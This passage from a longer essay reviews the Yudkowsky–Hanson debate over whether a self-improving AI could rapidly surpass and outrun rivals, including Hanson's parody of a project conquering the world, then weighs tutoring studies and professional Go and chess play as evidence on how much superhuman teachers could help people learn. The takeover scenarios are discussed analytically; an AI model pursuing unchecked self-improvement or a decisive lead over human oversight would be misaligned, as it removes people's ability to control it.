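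The reactor comparison supports the idea of a threshold better than it supports a fast takeoff. Whether growth continues depends on *k*, but its speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. If each round needed a month of experiments, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. A foom in weeks requires much larger gains per round, or rounds that take minutes. Yudkowsky expected both, because a cleverer designer would find bigger improvements and computers run much faster than neurons.

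He used the same reasoning to explain Engelbart's failure. Cutting and pasting saves a writer some typing, but most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, and the software did not help with that. If Engelbart overestimated the labour of typing by a factor of ten, an expected 20% gain in productivity would be only 2%. Engelbart's laboratory also got most of its technology from other people. If it produced 1% of the progress it relied on, becoming 50% more productive would speed up that progress by only 0.5%. UberTool might have done better if its tool had been a mind that could gradually take over the work done by the outside world.

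Engelbart's experience shows that a small team can't easily get ahead of everyone else while it depends on their work, and Yudkowsky agreed. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that could do that work itself. But a self-improving AI would also start out dependent on chips, electricity and data from elsewhere, and any part of the process that stayed outside its control would slow it down, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument.

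### Hanson's test against history

Hanson reasoned that if changes at the deeper levels mattered most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them. The arrival of human culture should have made a much larger difference than farming or industry, and writing and science should have been the main causes of later growth. But he found that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar amount. Few early farmers could write, and he thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking.

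Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy might replace the old kind and leave the country with fewer wolves. Hanson answered that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect these ideas to if they could not be connected to the historical record. Yudkowsky was right about the wolves, but he never offered a better measure, so it is hard to say what historical evidence would have counted against him.

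The disagreement was partly about method. Hanson wanted forecasts to rely on ideas that had already worked in familiar cases, such as economists' ideas about growth. He compared "flatline or foom" to an entrepreneur's claim that every model of future demand shows either hardly any growth or spectacular growth, so even a 0.1% chance of spectacular growth would justify the investment. But few million-dollar investments ever earn billions, however often they do in models on paper.

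Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers would have lacked enough evidence to make that prediction. His rule of relying on tested ideas is sensible for most new technologies, but it would miss the rare one that is unlike anything before it.

### Cities and betterness

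In a 2010 post, Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion by applying it to cities. He noted that the land around New York had been worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because so many people wanted to be near one another. He then imagined that some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better one. Everyone pays trillions to live there, and the geniuses spend the profits on better theories and finally on conquering the world. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because cities work well by getting a huge number of details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody would ever know enough to redesign one from scratch.

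Hanson's 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion* parodies the idea of an intelligence explosion. Someone discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits. Above all, he uses it to improve the theory itself, and before long he can make everything better. The story is absurd because the things that make a person healthy have little in common with those that make him well organised. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was a similar word, a name for being better at many different mental tasks.

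The parody works against the view that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more of. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a program could become better at designing AI systems, because such a program would not need a theory of everything. Here too, its gains would extend to physics or teaching only if they transferred across domains, or if the program could build other systems that learned those fields.

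### Knowledge and who can copy it

If a mind is mostly a mass of details, then making a machine more capable means giving it more of them. Lenat drew this lesson from Eurisko and went on to start Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand in a logical form that a computer could use. Hanson found the approach reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He said that replacing all the English words in Cyc with meaningless symbols would show that the program knew almost nothing about the real world. Similarly, a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without the chimpanzee knowing anything about France.

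According to the assessment *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson asked the audience at Jane Street to imagine a group of people with improved brains living alone in a forest. He argued that ordinary people would still outcompete them because the rest of humanity had far more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that other animals had been accumulating useful adaptations for millions of years longer than humans, and humans still outcompeted them.

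These examples conflict less than they seem to. The people in Hanson's forest have slightly better brains and no library, while humans had much better brains than their rivals and could learn from one another. An AI might have both advantages. It could read most of what people have written, though it would still lack tacit knowledge.

Hanson also thought that rivals could copy much of what an AI learned. He argued that a lead lasts longest when nobody else can use the winner's discoveries. Early humans had genes that no chimpanzee could acquire, so their advantages spread only as humans did. Farming and industry spread more evenly because neighbours could imitate them. He expected AI projects to trade and copy improvements too, so many companies would grow together.

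Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could easily share what they learned. AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that one program could not use what another had learned. He thought that even two copies of the same program, if each learned about apples separately, might store the idea in ways that the other could not read. Learning something again would often take less work than translating it, so an improvement that one AI made to itself would tend to stay with that AI. Hanson replied that new technologies often start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and become standardised once people find out what works.

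Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how easily knowledge would pass between machines. Oddly, Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion, argued that it would be difficult, while Hanson, who doubted there would be one, thought it would be easy. Rapid progress is still possible when copying is easy, but one project can't keep the benefits to itself.

Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic about human pupils. He called the barrier to sharing an AI's improvements with a biological brain "essentially absolute", unless a benevolent superintelligence had the nanotechnology to rebuild the brain. In the discussion of Engelbart, he wrote that no software had ever turned an average user into someone like Engelbart, and doubted that anything a person could see, hear or do, which would include lessons, would be enough.

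Even one of the best-known advocates of a very large gap accepted a limit on what minds could pass on to people, though he was not writing about introductory mechanics, which millions of people have learned without becoming geniuses. His other reason for the limit was that a fast machine would not spend a year of its own time explaining an idea to someone who could barely grasp it, but this would not apply to a machine that wanted to teach.

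### After the debate

Yudkowsky restated his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report included in the 2013 book. It examines the economic return a mind gets from investing its own abilities in improving itself. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky thought that larger or faster minds mattered more than additional minds, and that better minds mattered more than either, so he expected better algorithms to matter most in an explosion. It also reports that he did not claim to know which decade AI would arrive in.

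Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from human evolution. In his 2008 posts, he argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He saw no reason why an intelligent designer should meet a slowdown just above the human brain when a blind process had met no obvious one on the way to it. Hanson replied that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains, which Yudkowsky also cited, was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. Evolution also worked on bodies, childhood and social life at the same time, so the dates of a few fossil species are only a rough guide to how hard it was to improve the brain.

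Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* is mainly about emulated human brains, but it includes a short summary of his case against a local explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints it. Hanson says that the scenario resembles the plot of a comic book, in which a lone genius builds a genius machine in a secret laboratory and the machine invents super-weapons. He then gives fifteen objections in a single paragraph. Here are some of them:

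- The overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research.
- Humans probably beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which might not have needed a very different brain.
- People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but this may be because many separate parts of the brain contribute to each task.
- A few geniuses do not produce most research progress, and intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work.

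One reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his flat statements implied, and Muehlhauser agreed. Most of the fifteen objections concern what has made humans successful or how research has gone so far. Even if true, these make a sudden leap by one small team less likely, but they don't limit what machines could eventually do.

### Where five writers stand

The later arguments by Caplan, Chollet and Deutsch overlap with this debate, but they don't line up behind either side.

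| | Is a large gap possible? | Would it come fast? | From one project? | General insight or accumulated knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, perhaps in weeks or hours | Probably | A few deep insights into how to build minds |
| Hanson | Yes | Much faster growth than today, but no overnight leap | Probably not | Accumulated knowledge and many small innovations |
| Caplan | He doubts it | No; he expects each gain to be smaller than the last | No clear position | Mostly specific knowledge, to judge by his work on schools |
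| Chollet | Yes, as a product of civilisation | No; he expects steady progress | No | Accumulated knowledge, much of it outside any one brain |
| Deutsch | In speed and memory, but not in kind | No clear forecast | No clear position | A general ability to explain, which people already have |

Hanson and Caplan both doubt an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about how capable AI will become. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson as writing that "future superintelligences will exist". He expected their abilities to come mainly from huge amounts of knowledge and computing power. He disputes that one system would get there almost overnight and leave its rivals behind. Caplan doubts both that AI will improve so quickly and that it will become so capable.

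Hanson's slower growth would still be fast by ordinary standards. He estimated from the pattern of earlier transitions that the next great innovation might bring an economy that doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A government would have more time to respond than in Yudkowsky's scenario, but not much.

Deutsch and Yudkowsky, by contrast, agree that a general ability sets humans apart from chimpanzees. Deutsch thinks there is probably no higher kind of ability, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why improvement should stop at the human kind. Evidence that AI learns slowly in each new field would support Hanson and Chollet, but it would not help much in deciding between Deutsch and Yudkowsky.

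### How the predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about 15 years after the debate began, reviews the predictions in the collected text that events had already tested. It puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though Yudkowsky clearly won some points.

Modern language models learn from text, without the hand-written facts that Cyc relied on, and they can do far more. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before emulated brains, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. AI has since advanced far more than emulation. The assessment gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men said they were very uncertain about dates.

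Hanson predicted the role of computing power better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky guessed that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, and he expected progress to depend mostly on algorithms. Instead, modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. The computing power used for the biggest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase.

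Yudkowsky's guess about desktops could still be true. He later suggested that recent progress had needed so much computing power because human researchers weren't clever enough to do without it. A superintelligence might need less, but his view was wrong as a forecast of how people would build AI. A reader of the assessment defended him, pointing out that better algorithms had let some models match others ten times their size. This shows that algorithms matter too, but developers usually used the savings to make even larger models.

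The assessment also favors Hanson in the argument about copying. Most AI projects came to use the same basic design, a neural network called the transformer, so an improvement for one could help many others. Developers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks. They can even combine two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them, if both have the same design and training data.

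Several readers disputed this verdict. One said that averaging worked only for image generators, and that one language model could learn from another only by training on its output. Developers have since merged language models descended from the same original. Another reader thought that companies mostly trained new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Machines seem to share what they have learned more easily than he predicted, though only closely related ones can do it as easily as copying a file.

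It is less clear who was right about the need for human knowledge. Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero supported him, because it surpassed human players without studying their games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that did well without much human knowledge. Among programs for more complicated games, DeepMind's StarCraft II program needed human data to get started, as the assessment points out. The assessment says the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned by playing against itself, with rewards that people had designed.

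Large language models are harder to fit into either account. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers carefully choose the mixture of text and code, which seems to fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But a single model of fairly simple design can translate, write software and answer questions about medicine, which is closer to the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2008, he argued that a machine couldn't do biology research as people do without being able to learn many other jobs. He compared a machine with only one such skill to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

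Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had supported his side even more strongly than he had argued at the time. The assessment accepts that such models are surprisingly general, but its author could not find a clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would be so general. The two men's disagreement about insights is also hard to judge. Yudkowsky thought that about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated AI from human-level intelligence, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements to GPT-3, but both models are transformers, and the transformer looks a lot like a major insight.

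One reader suggested that Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on very general designs and on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and that Hanson had one on computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world.

Yudkowsky had also described some outcomes that would count against him. In one, from a December 2008 post, programmers push an AI steadily up to average human ability, but the AI doesn't understand its own workings well enough to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would be a hit against him "to some degree". Language models have progressed much more like this than like a program in a basement that suddenly rewrites itself.

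His stronger prediction was that such an AI should not be able to pass the level of a very clever human and go on improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. He expected the steepest part of the rise to begin when a machine could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. So far, people still direct AI research, at several rival companies whose models are close in capability.

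## Does a better teacher produce much better pupils?

The sceptical argument about the physics lesson depends on how much of a pupil's time a better teacher could save. Nobody has studied under a superhuman teacher, but researchers have compared ordinary classes with excellent tutors and, more recently, human tutors with machines. They usually report their results as effect sizes, as the studies of transfer do. If scores in an ordinary class have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a tutor who raises the average by 4 marks has an effect of 0.4, and the average tutored pupil beats about 66% of the class. A tutor who raised the average by 20 marks would have an effect of 2, and the average tutored pupil would beat about 98% of the class.

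### Bloom's two standard deviations

The best-known claim about tutoring is that its effect size is 2, meaning that it raises the average score by two standard deviations, or "sigmas". The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the claim popular with *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), which relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to one of three ways of learning probability or cartography for three weeks. Some sat in a conventional class of about 30. Others sat in a similar class that used "mastery learning", in which children who did badly on a quiz got corrections and then took a second quiz. The rest had a tutor as well as the corrections and second quizzes. The average child in the mastery class beat 84% of the conventional class, and the average tutored child beat 98%.

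Bloom concluded that most children could learn far more than they do, and that schools needed a cheaper way to achieve this than tutoring. Tutoring may have helped partly because tutored children spent more than 90% of the lesson on the task, compared with about 65% in the conventional class. They therefore spent at least 38% more time working in the same lesson. This supports the advocate's reply that much of a pupil's time goes to waste, but once a pupil is working for 90% of the lesson, even a perfect teacher can increase that time by only another 11%. Any larger gain has to come from pupils learning more in the same working time.

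Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas, reexamined the two dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. He expected poor research but found small, well-designed experiments with a real two-sigma effect. But tutoring was only part of the cause. Mastery learning without a tutor had an effect of about 1.1 sigma, so corrections and second quizzes probably explain more than half of the total. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored children's scores rose by 30 percentage points between the first quiz and the second, although Bloom had written that these children needed very little corrective work. The tutors also had special training, and according to Burke the extra quizzes and corrections gave their pupils about an hour more instruction a week.

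The tests were narrow too. Anania and Burke chose probability and cartography because the children knew nothing about them, and they tested only what the children had just studied. This makes a large effect easier to produce. A 1982 review of tutoring found an average effect of 0.84 on tests the researchers wrote themselves, but only 0.27 on standardised tests.

Across all the tests in its 65 studies, that review found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and only one study, of 32 students, reached two. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37, and none of the studies reached two. Both averages include good and poor programmes. In one of the better ones, trained tutors taught Chicago high-school students two at a time for 45 minutes a day, and the students' mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations.

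Education Next estimates that two standard deviations equal about five years of learning for older pupils, so an effect of 0.37 standard deviations would be worth nearly a year. The Chicago programme doubled or even tripled its students' normal yearly gains in mathematics. Good human tutoring is therefore one of the most effective things a school can buy, but it doesn't enable pupils to learn a year's course in a week.

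Computer programs were tutoring pupils long before language models. Slides on the National Academies website list two reviews of such programs with average effects of about 0.75, twice the figure for human tutors. The tests probably explain some of the difference, because one of the averages covers only 39 "properly aligned" studies, which presumably means their tests matched what the program had taught.

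### The navy's Digital Tutor

One program produced gains well beyond two standard deviations. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, wanted to give navy recruits years' worth of expertise in computer networks in 16 weeks. The developers auditioned experts in the subject, chose 24 who were also good at teaching one-on-one, and built a program called the Digital Tutor that imitated them. It set recruits problems on real computer systems, questioned right answers as well as wrong ones, and rarely gave direct hints.

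*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the final test, held in 2012. Fletcher and Morrison worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, the independent evaluator. They compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor with 12 graduates of a longer classroom course and 12 experienced technicians, whose commanders had picked them as especially capable. The three groups had similar scores on a military test of general mental ability.

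| | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 16 weeks | 35 weeks | 9.6 years on average |
| Network faults attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Network faults solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The size of the recruits' advantage over experienced technicians in fixing faults depends on how it is calculated. Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, put the effect size at 0.85. Two years later, the same two evaluators put it at 4.19. The published averages give 0.85 if the difference between the groups is divided by how much scores varied from one fault to the next. They give 4.19 if it is divided by how much total scores varied between teams, with a correction for small samples. Each group had only four teams of three people,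 and teams tend to vary less than individuals do. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.37 for ordinary tutoring, which is based on how much individual pupils vary. A more informative comparison is that the recruits solved twice as many faults as the technicians in the same two and a half days.

The knowledge test did measure individuals, and the effect there was 3.11 over the technicians and 3.54 over the classroom graduates. The comparison with the graduates is fairer, because technicians on large ships often have to specialise and their training may be out of date. The choice of faults may also have put the technicians at a disadvantage, because the evaluators took the faults from reports that ships had sent ashore when their own technicians couldn't solve the problem.

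A commenter on *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a LessWrong post about the project, worried that the program had taught to the test, since its developers presumably knew how the evaluators would examine the recruits. That worry is reasonable for a school subject, where nobody knows how pupils will later use what they learn, but it matters less for a navy job because the test closely resembled the job. A later version of the course also trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed. Six months after they finished, all but one of those who had looked for work in the field had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. The project had no comparison group, but these results didn't depend on the developers' test.

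The 16 weeks could outdo nine years because a program can set one instructive fault after another, while a technician on a ship may wait months for the next one. An earlier program called Sherlock did the same for Air Force technicians who repaired electronic test equipment. On difficult and rare faults, 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock produced about as much improvement as four years on the job, nearly all of which went to other work. The advocate is therefore right that a good teacher can cut a great deal of wasted time from learning skills that people normally pick up through experience.

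The Digital Tutor saved much less time when compared with full-time study. It took a little under half as long as the classroom course and produced far better graduates, but its recruits still spent six hours a day with the program and two more in a study hall, for a total of 640 hours over 16 five-day weeks.

Before the program was complete, expert human tutors taught another dozen recruits for 15 of the 16 weeks, and these recruits also easily outscored experienced technicians on a knowledge test. On the parts of the test that both groups took, later graduates of the finished program averaged 158 points and the human-tutored group averaged 144, a difference that chance could explain. In computer security, the developers lost their expert tutor at short notice and relied heavily on lectures, and the program's graduates did no better than the classroom group. Most of the program's success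 therefore seems to have come from teaching that the best human tutors could already provide. These results are strong evidence that the best human training is much better than ordinary training, but they provide little evidence about how far a teacher could surpass the best human.

### AI tutors and unaided tests

A language model can tutor a pupil for a few cents, but it can also do the pupil's homework, so a trial has to test pupils without the AI to show whether they have learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that would give them answers, others with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a control group practised without AI. Both AI groups did much better than the control group during practice. All three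 groups then took an exam on the same topics without AI. The students who had used the unrestricted version scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the hints did about as well as the control group.

Unrestricted access to AI doesn't always do harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students could use AI in half of the sessions. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and students from the AI sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead on another unaided test, an effect size of 0.21. Both tests had new questions, but on the topic the students had already studied.

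How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write the essay got high marks for it but had lost their advantage a week later. This second group was very small, and students chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards using the same AI for help rather than answers. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

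The measured effect of an AI tutor also depends on what the comparison group did. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria that offered secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft Copilot and a teacher to guide them. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the control group on a pen-and-paper test without the AI, and also did better in their end-of-year exams, which covered material beyond the programme. But the control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra teaching.

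The best-known trial in physics compared an AI tutor with a stronger alternative, a class built around discussion and problem-solving. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 Harvard students each took one lesson in such a class and another at home with an AI tutor that the researchers had carefully designed. The typical student learned about twice as much from the AI, usually in less time. The students took the tests without the tutor, but right after each lesson and on that lesson's content. The gain is impressive for a single lesson, but it doesn't show that students would finish a whole course in half the time, because they would still have to remember the early lessons when they reached the later ones.

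### AI tutors and human tutors

A superintelligence would have to beat the best human tutor, so trials that compare AI with tutors are more relevant than trials that compare it with classes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports one such trial, in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools chatted about mathematics with a Google model or with human tutors. Pupils who had worked with the model then solved unfamiliar problems from later topics on their own 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted only with human tutors. Few other trials test new material in this way. But the developers ran the trial themselves, called it exploratory, and had human tutors supervise the model.

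The largest comparison, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026), involved 2,383 people and used the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human expert, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions and no help. The human tutors taught by video call and the AI tutors by text. Participants with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one or two more correct answers out of 27. The average difference between AI and human tutors was about half a percentage point, small enough for the researchers to call them equivalent. Human tutors had a slight lead in the verbal section, where the data did not establish equivalence.

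The AI tutors' effect was about 0.38 standard deviations, very close to the 0.37 that the 2020 review found for human tutoring. The match is partly luck, because the standard deviation here measures how much participants' improvements varied, not how much their scores did. The study had no group that practised GRE problems without a tutor, so practice may account for much of the gain. Nobody took a test weeks later. Handshake AI, which employed the researchers, also funded the study.

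*StudentBench* is the most useful study here because it tested 13 AI tutors of very different ability. If better teachers produced much better pupils, the best models' pupils should have learned much more than the others. Experienced human tutors saw clear differences between the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and preferred those from Anthropic's Opus models. But some models with poor ratings still produced as much learning as human tutors. Six models individually matched human tutors, including Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model that cost less than seven cents a session. GPT-5.5 Pro cost more than $21 a session but produced a smaller average gain than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was cheaper and quicker.

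Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed compensated for weaker teaching. GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds to reply, while the fastest model took two. In the mathematics section, faster replies were correlated with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more practice with larger gains. If speed caused the larger gains, a superintelligence could add only a little by replying even faster, because a two-second wait is already short.

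This result fits the sceptic's claim that once teaching is good, making it better adds little, but it is far from conclusive. An hour is too short for much difference to appear, and every model worked from the same two basic prompts. Ratings of lesson plans may also be a poor measure of teaching, because an expert can reward only the improvements he recognises, and a better lesson might look odd to him.

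Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that people could improve themselves recursively. A teaching machine would make people more capable, and they would then use the machine better and become more capable still. They claim to have established only the first step. The later steps require pupils to become better learners. An hour of teaching that adds six points to a GRE score is no evidence that they do, and research on far transfer gives little reason to expect it.

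### How much practice a pupil needs

*An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (Koedinger et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million attempts at exercises in mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to university. The students used online systems that helped them when they made mistakes. On their first attempt at a skill, students in the lower half averaged about 55% correct and those in the upper half about 75%. After that, both groups typically improved by about 2.5 percentage points with each attempt.

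Suppose a student has learned a skill once he gets it right 80% of the time, and each attempt raises his success rate by 2.5 percentage points. A student who starts at 75% needs two more attempts, and one who starts at 55% needs ten. The second student looks five times slower, although he learns just as much from each attempt. He needs more attempts mostly because he knew less at the beginning.

A sceptic can use this result to estimate how long the physics lesson would take. If introductory mechanics consists of 100 separate skills and an adult starts each at 55% accuracy, he needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 80% on all of them, at 2.5 points per attempt. That takes 100 hours at ten attempts an hour, not counting explanations or forgetting. A tutor that knew exactly which skills he already had could save some of those hours, but it could save the rest only by raising the gain per attempt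 above 2.5 points.

The study doesn't show whether a better teacher would produce much better pupils, because all the students learned from broadly similar software. They may have improved at the same rate because of a limit of the human brain or a limit of the exercises. The Harvard result suggests that students learn more per hour from some kinds of teaching than from others.

The pupil's memory sets firmer limits. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a tutor has to introduce a complicated idea in pieces and wait until the pupil knows each one well enough to stop thinking about it. A better tutor might choose better pieces, but it could not present them all at once, however clearly it explained them.

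People also forget. The AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment lost almost half of their lead within a week, although the two tests had different questions. Teachers counter forgetting by reviewing old material after a delay, and the delay is part of what makes the review useful. A superintelligent tutor could schedule each review, perhaps far better than any human teacher, but the pupil would still have to wait between reviews. Even if a pupil needed only 50 hours of study, he might have to spread them over several months to remember much a year later.

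All of these studies compare teachers at or below the level of the best humans. They can't show whether an undiscovered method would teach mechanics ten times faster, just as timing horses in 1800 would not have shown how fast a car could go. But they make it harder to assume that such a method exists, because the gains across a wide range of human and machine tutors are mostly a fraction of a standard deviation. The larger gains come from narrow tests, from comparisons with ordinary classes or from jobs in which useful practice is rare. The invented pupil with a 400-hour course already has an excellent human tutor, so he already gets most of those gains.

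Intuition is a poor guide to how much AI improves test scores. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had not been allowed to use AI how much it would have raised their scores on the second test. These students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, but the real effect was 3.9. Students who had used AI guessed 3.0.

### Persuading and teaching

AI already seems to be better than people at persuasion, another way of changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The people being persuaded had ordinary human brains, so anyone who thinks pupils' brains limit what a better teacher can achieve has to explain why they didn't limit AI persuasion to the same degree.

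Persuasion requires much less of the listener than teaching requires of the pupil. Someone who decides to give £5 to a charity already knows how to give money, and he has to change his mind only once, while the persuader is still talking to him. A physics pupil has to learn a skill and use it later, alone, on problems he has never seen. A tutor could convince him within a minute that a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate, but he still couldn't calculate when either would land.

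The meaning of "three times as effective" also depends on the starting success rate. If canvassers won over two people in a hundred and a machine won over six, the machine would be three times as effective but would still fail with 94. Most pupils of a competent physics tutor learn at least some physics, so the tutor's success rate has much less room to rise.

Persuasion could still help with teaching, because many adults who would like to know physics never do the exercises. If a tutor persuaded someone to practise for an hour a day instead of ten minutes, that person would finish the course in about a sixth of the time, even if they learned no more from each problem.

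## What people have learned from superhuman Go and chess programs

In the tutoring trials, no teacher was clearly better than the best humans. Go and chess offer a harder test of how well skill transfers between minds, because programs have played far better than any human for years and professionals study with them. Records of professional play in both games go back many decades, so researchers can check whether the professionals improved.

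In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move, the 37th of one game. In 2017 Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten Ke and won 89–11.

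### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. It used a superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move he made and after the move the program would have made. If his move left him with a 47% chance and the program's would have left him with 50%, he had lost three percentage points. A move counted as novel if no earlier game in the records had the same sequence of moves up to and including it.

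Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with higher quality. Some players no doubt memorised the programs' openings, but memorisation can't explain the whole gain, because moves that differed from the program's choice also improved.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar change. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a total gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

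Two percentage points per move is a lot between human players. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so someone who saved two points on every move would save 60 in total, more than the 50 between an even game and a certain win. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the program's estimates assume that both players continue as well as it would, while human opponents often fail to punish mistakes and have also been studying with the same programs.

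The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and a study described by Bilalić and colleagues supports this. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the free program did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The comparison isn't perfect, because soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

Go professionals at first saw only AlphaGo's moves, and later got a program that also showed them its reasoning, such as the continuations it had considered. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analyzes 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and finds that their play improved after the second program, not after AlphaGo.

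It is less clear how long players will go on learning. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players may have finished adopting the new moves. Beheim also notes that programs trained without any human games rediscovered much of human opening play. Ke Jie's verdict was therefore too harsh, at least about openings.

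The change in playing style has been more lasting. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which covers professional games up to 2026, measures how strongly the outcome in each part of the board depends on the other parts. Since AI arrived, professionals have maintained more of these dependencies, as the programs do. Players apparently learned to handle the more complicated positions that result, though such positions aren't necessarily better.

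### Chess had its teachers earlier

By the early 2000s, top chess players could no longer beat the best programs running on ordinary PCs. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of strong programs, and found that the quality of the players' decisions mostly rose steadily over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet arrived together.

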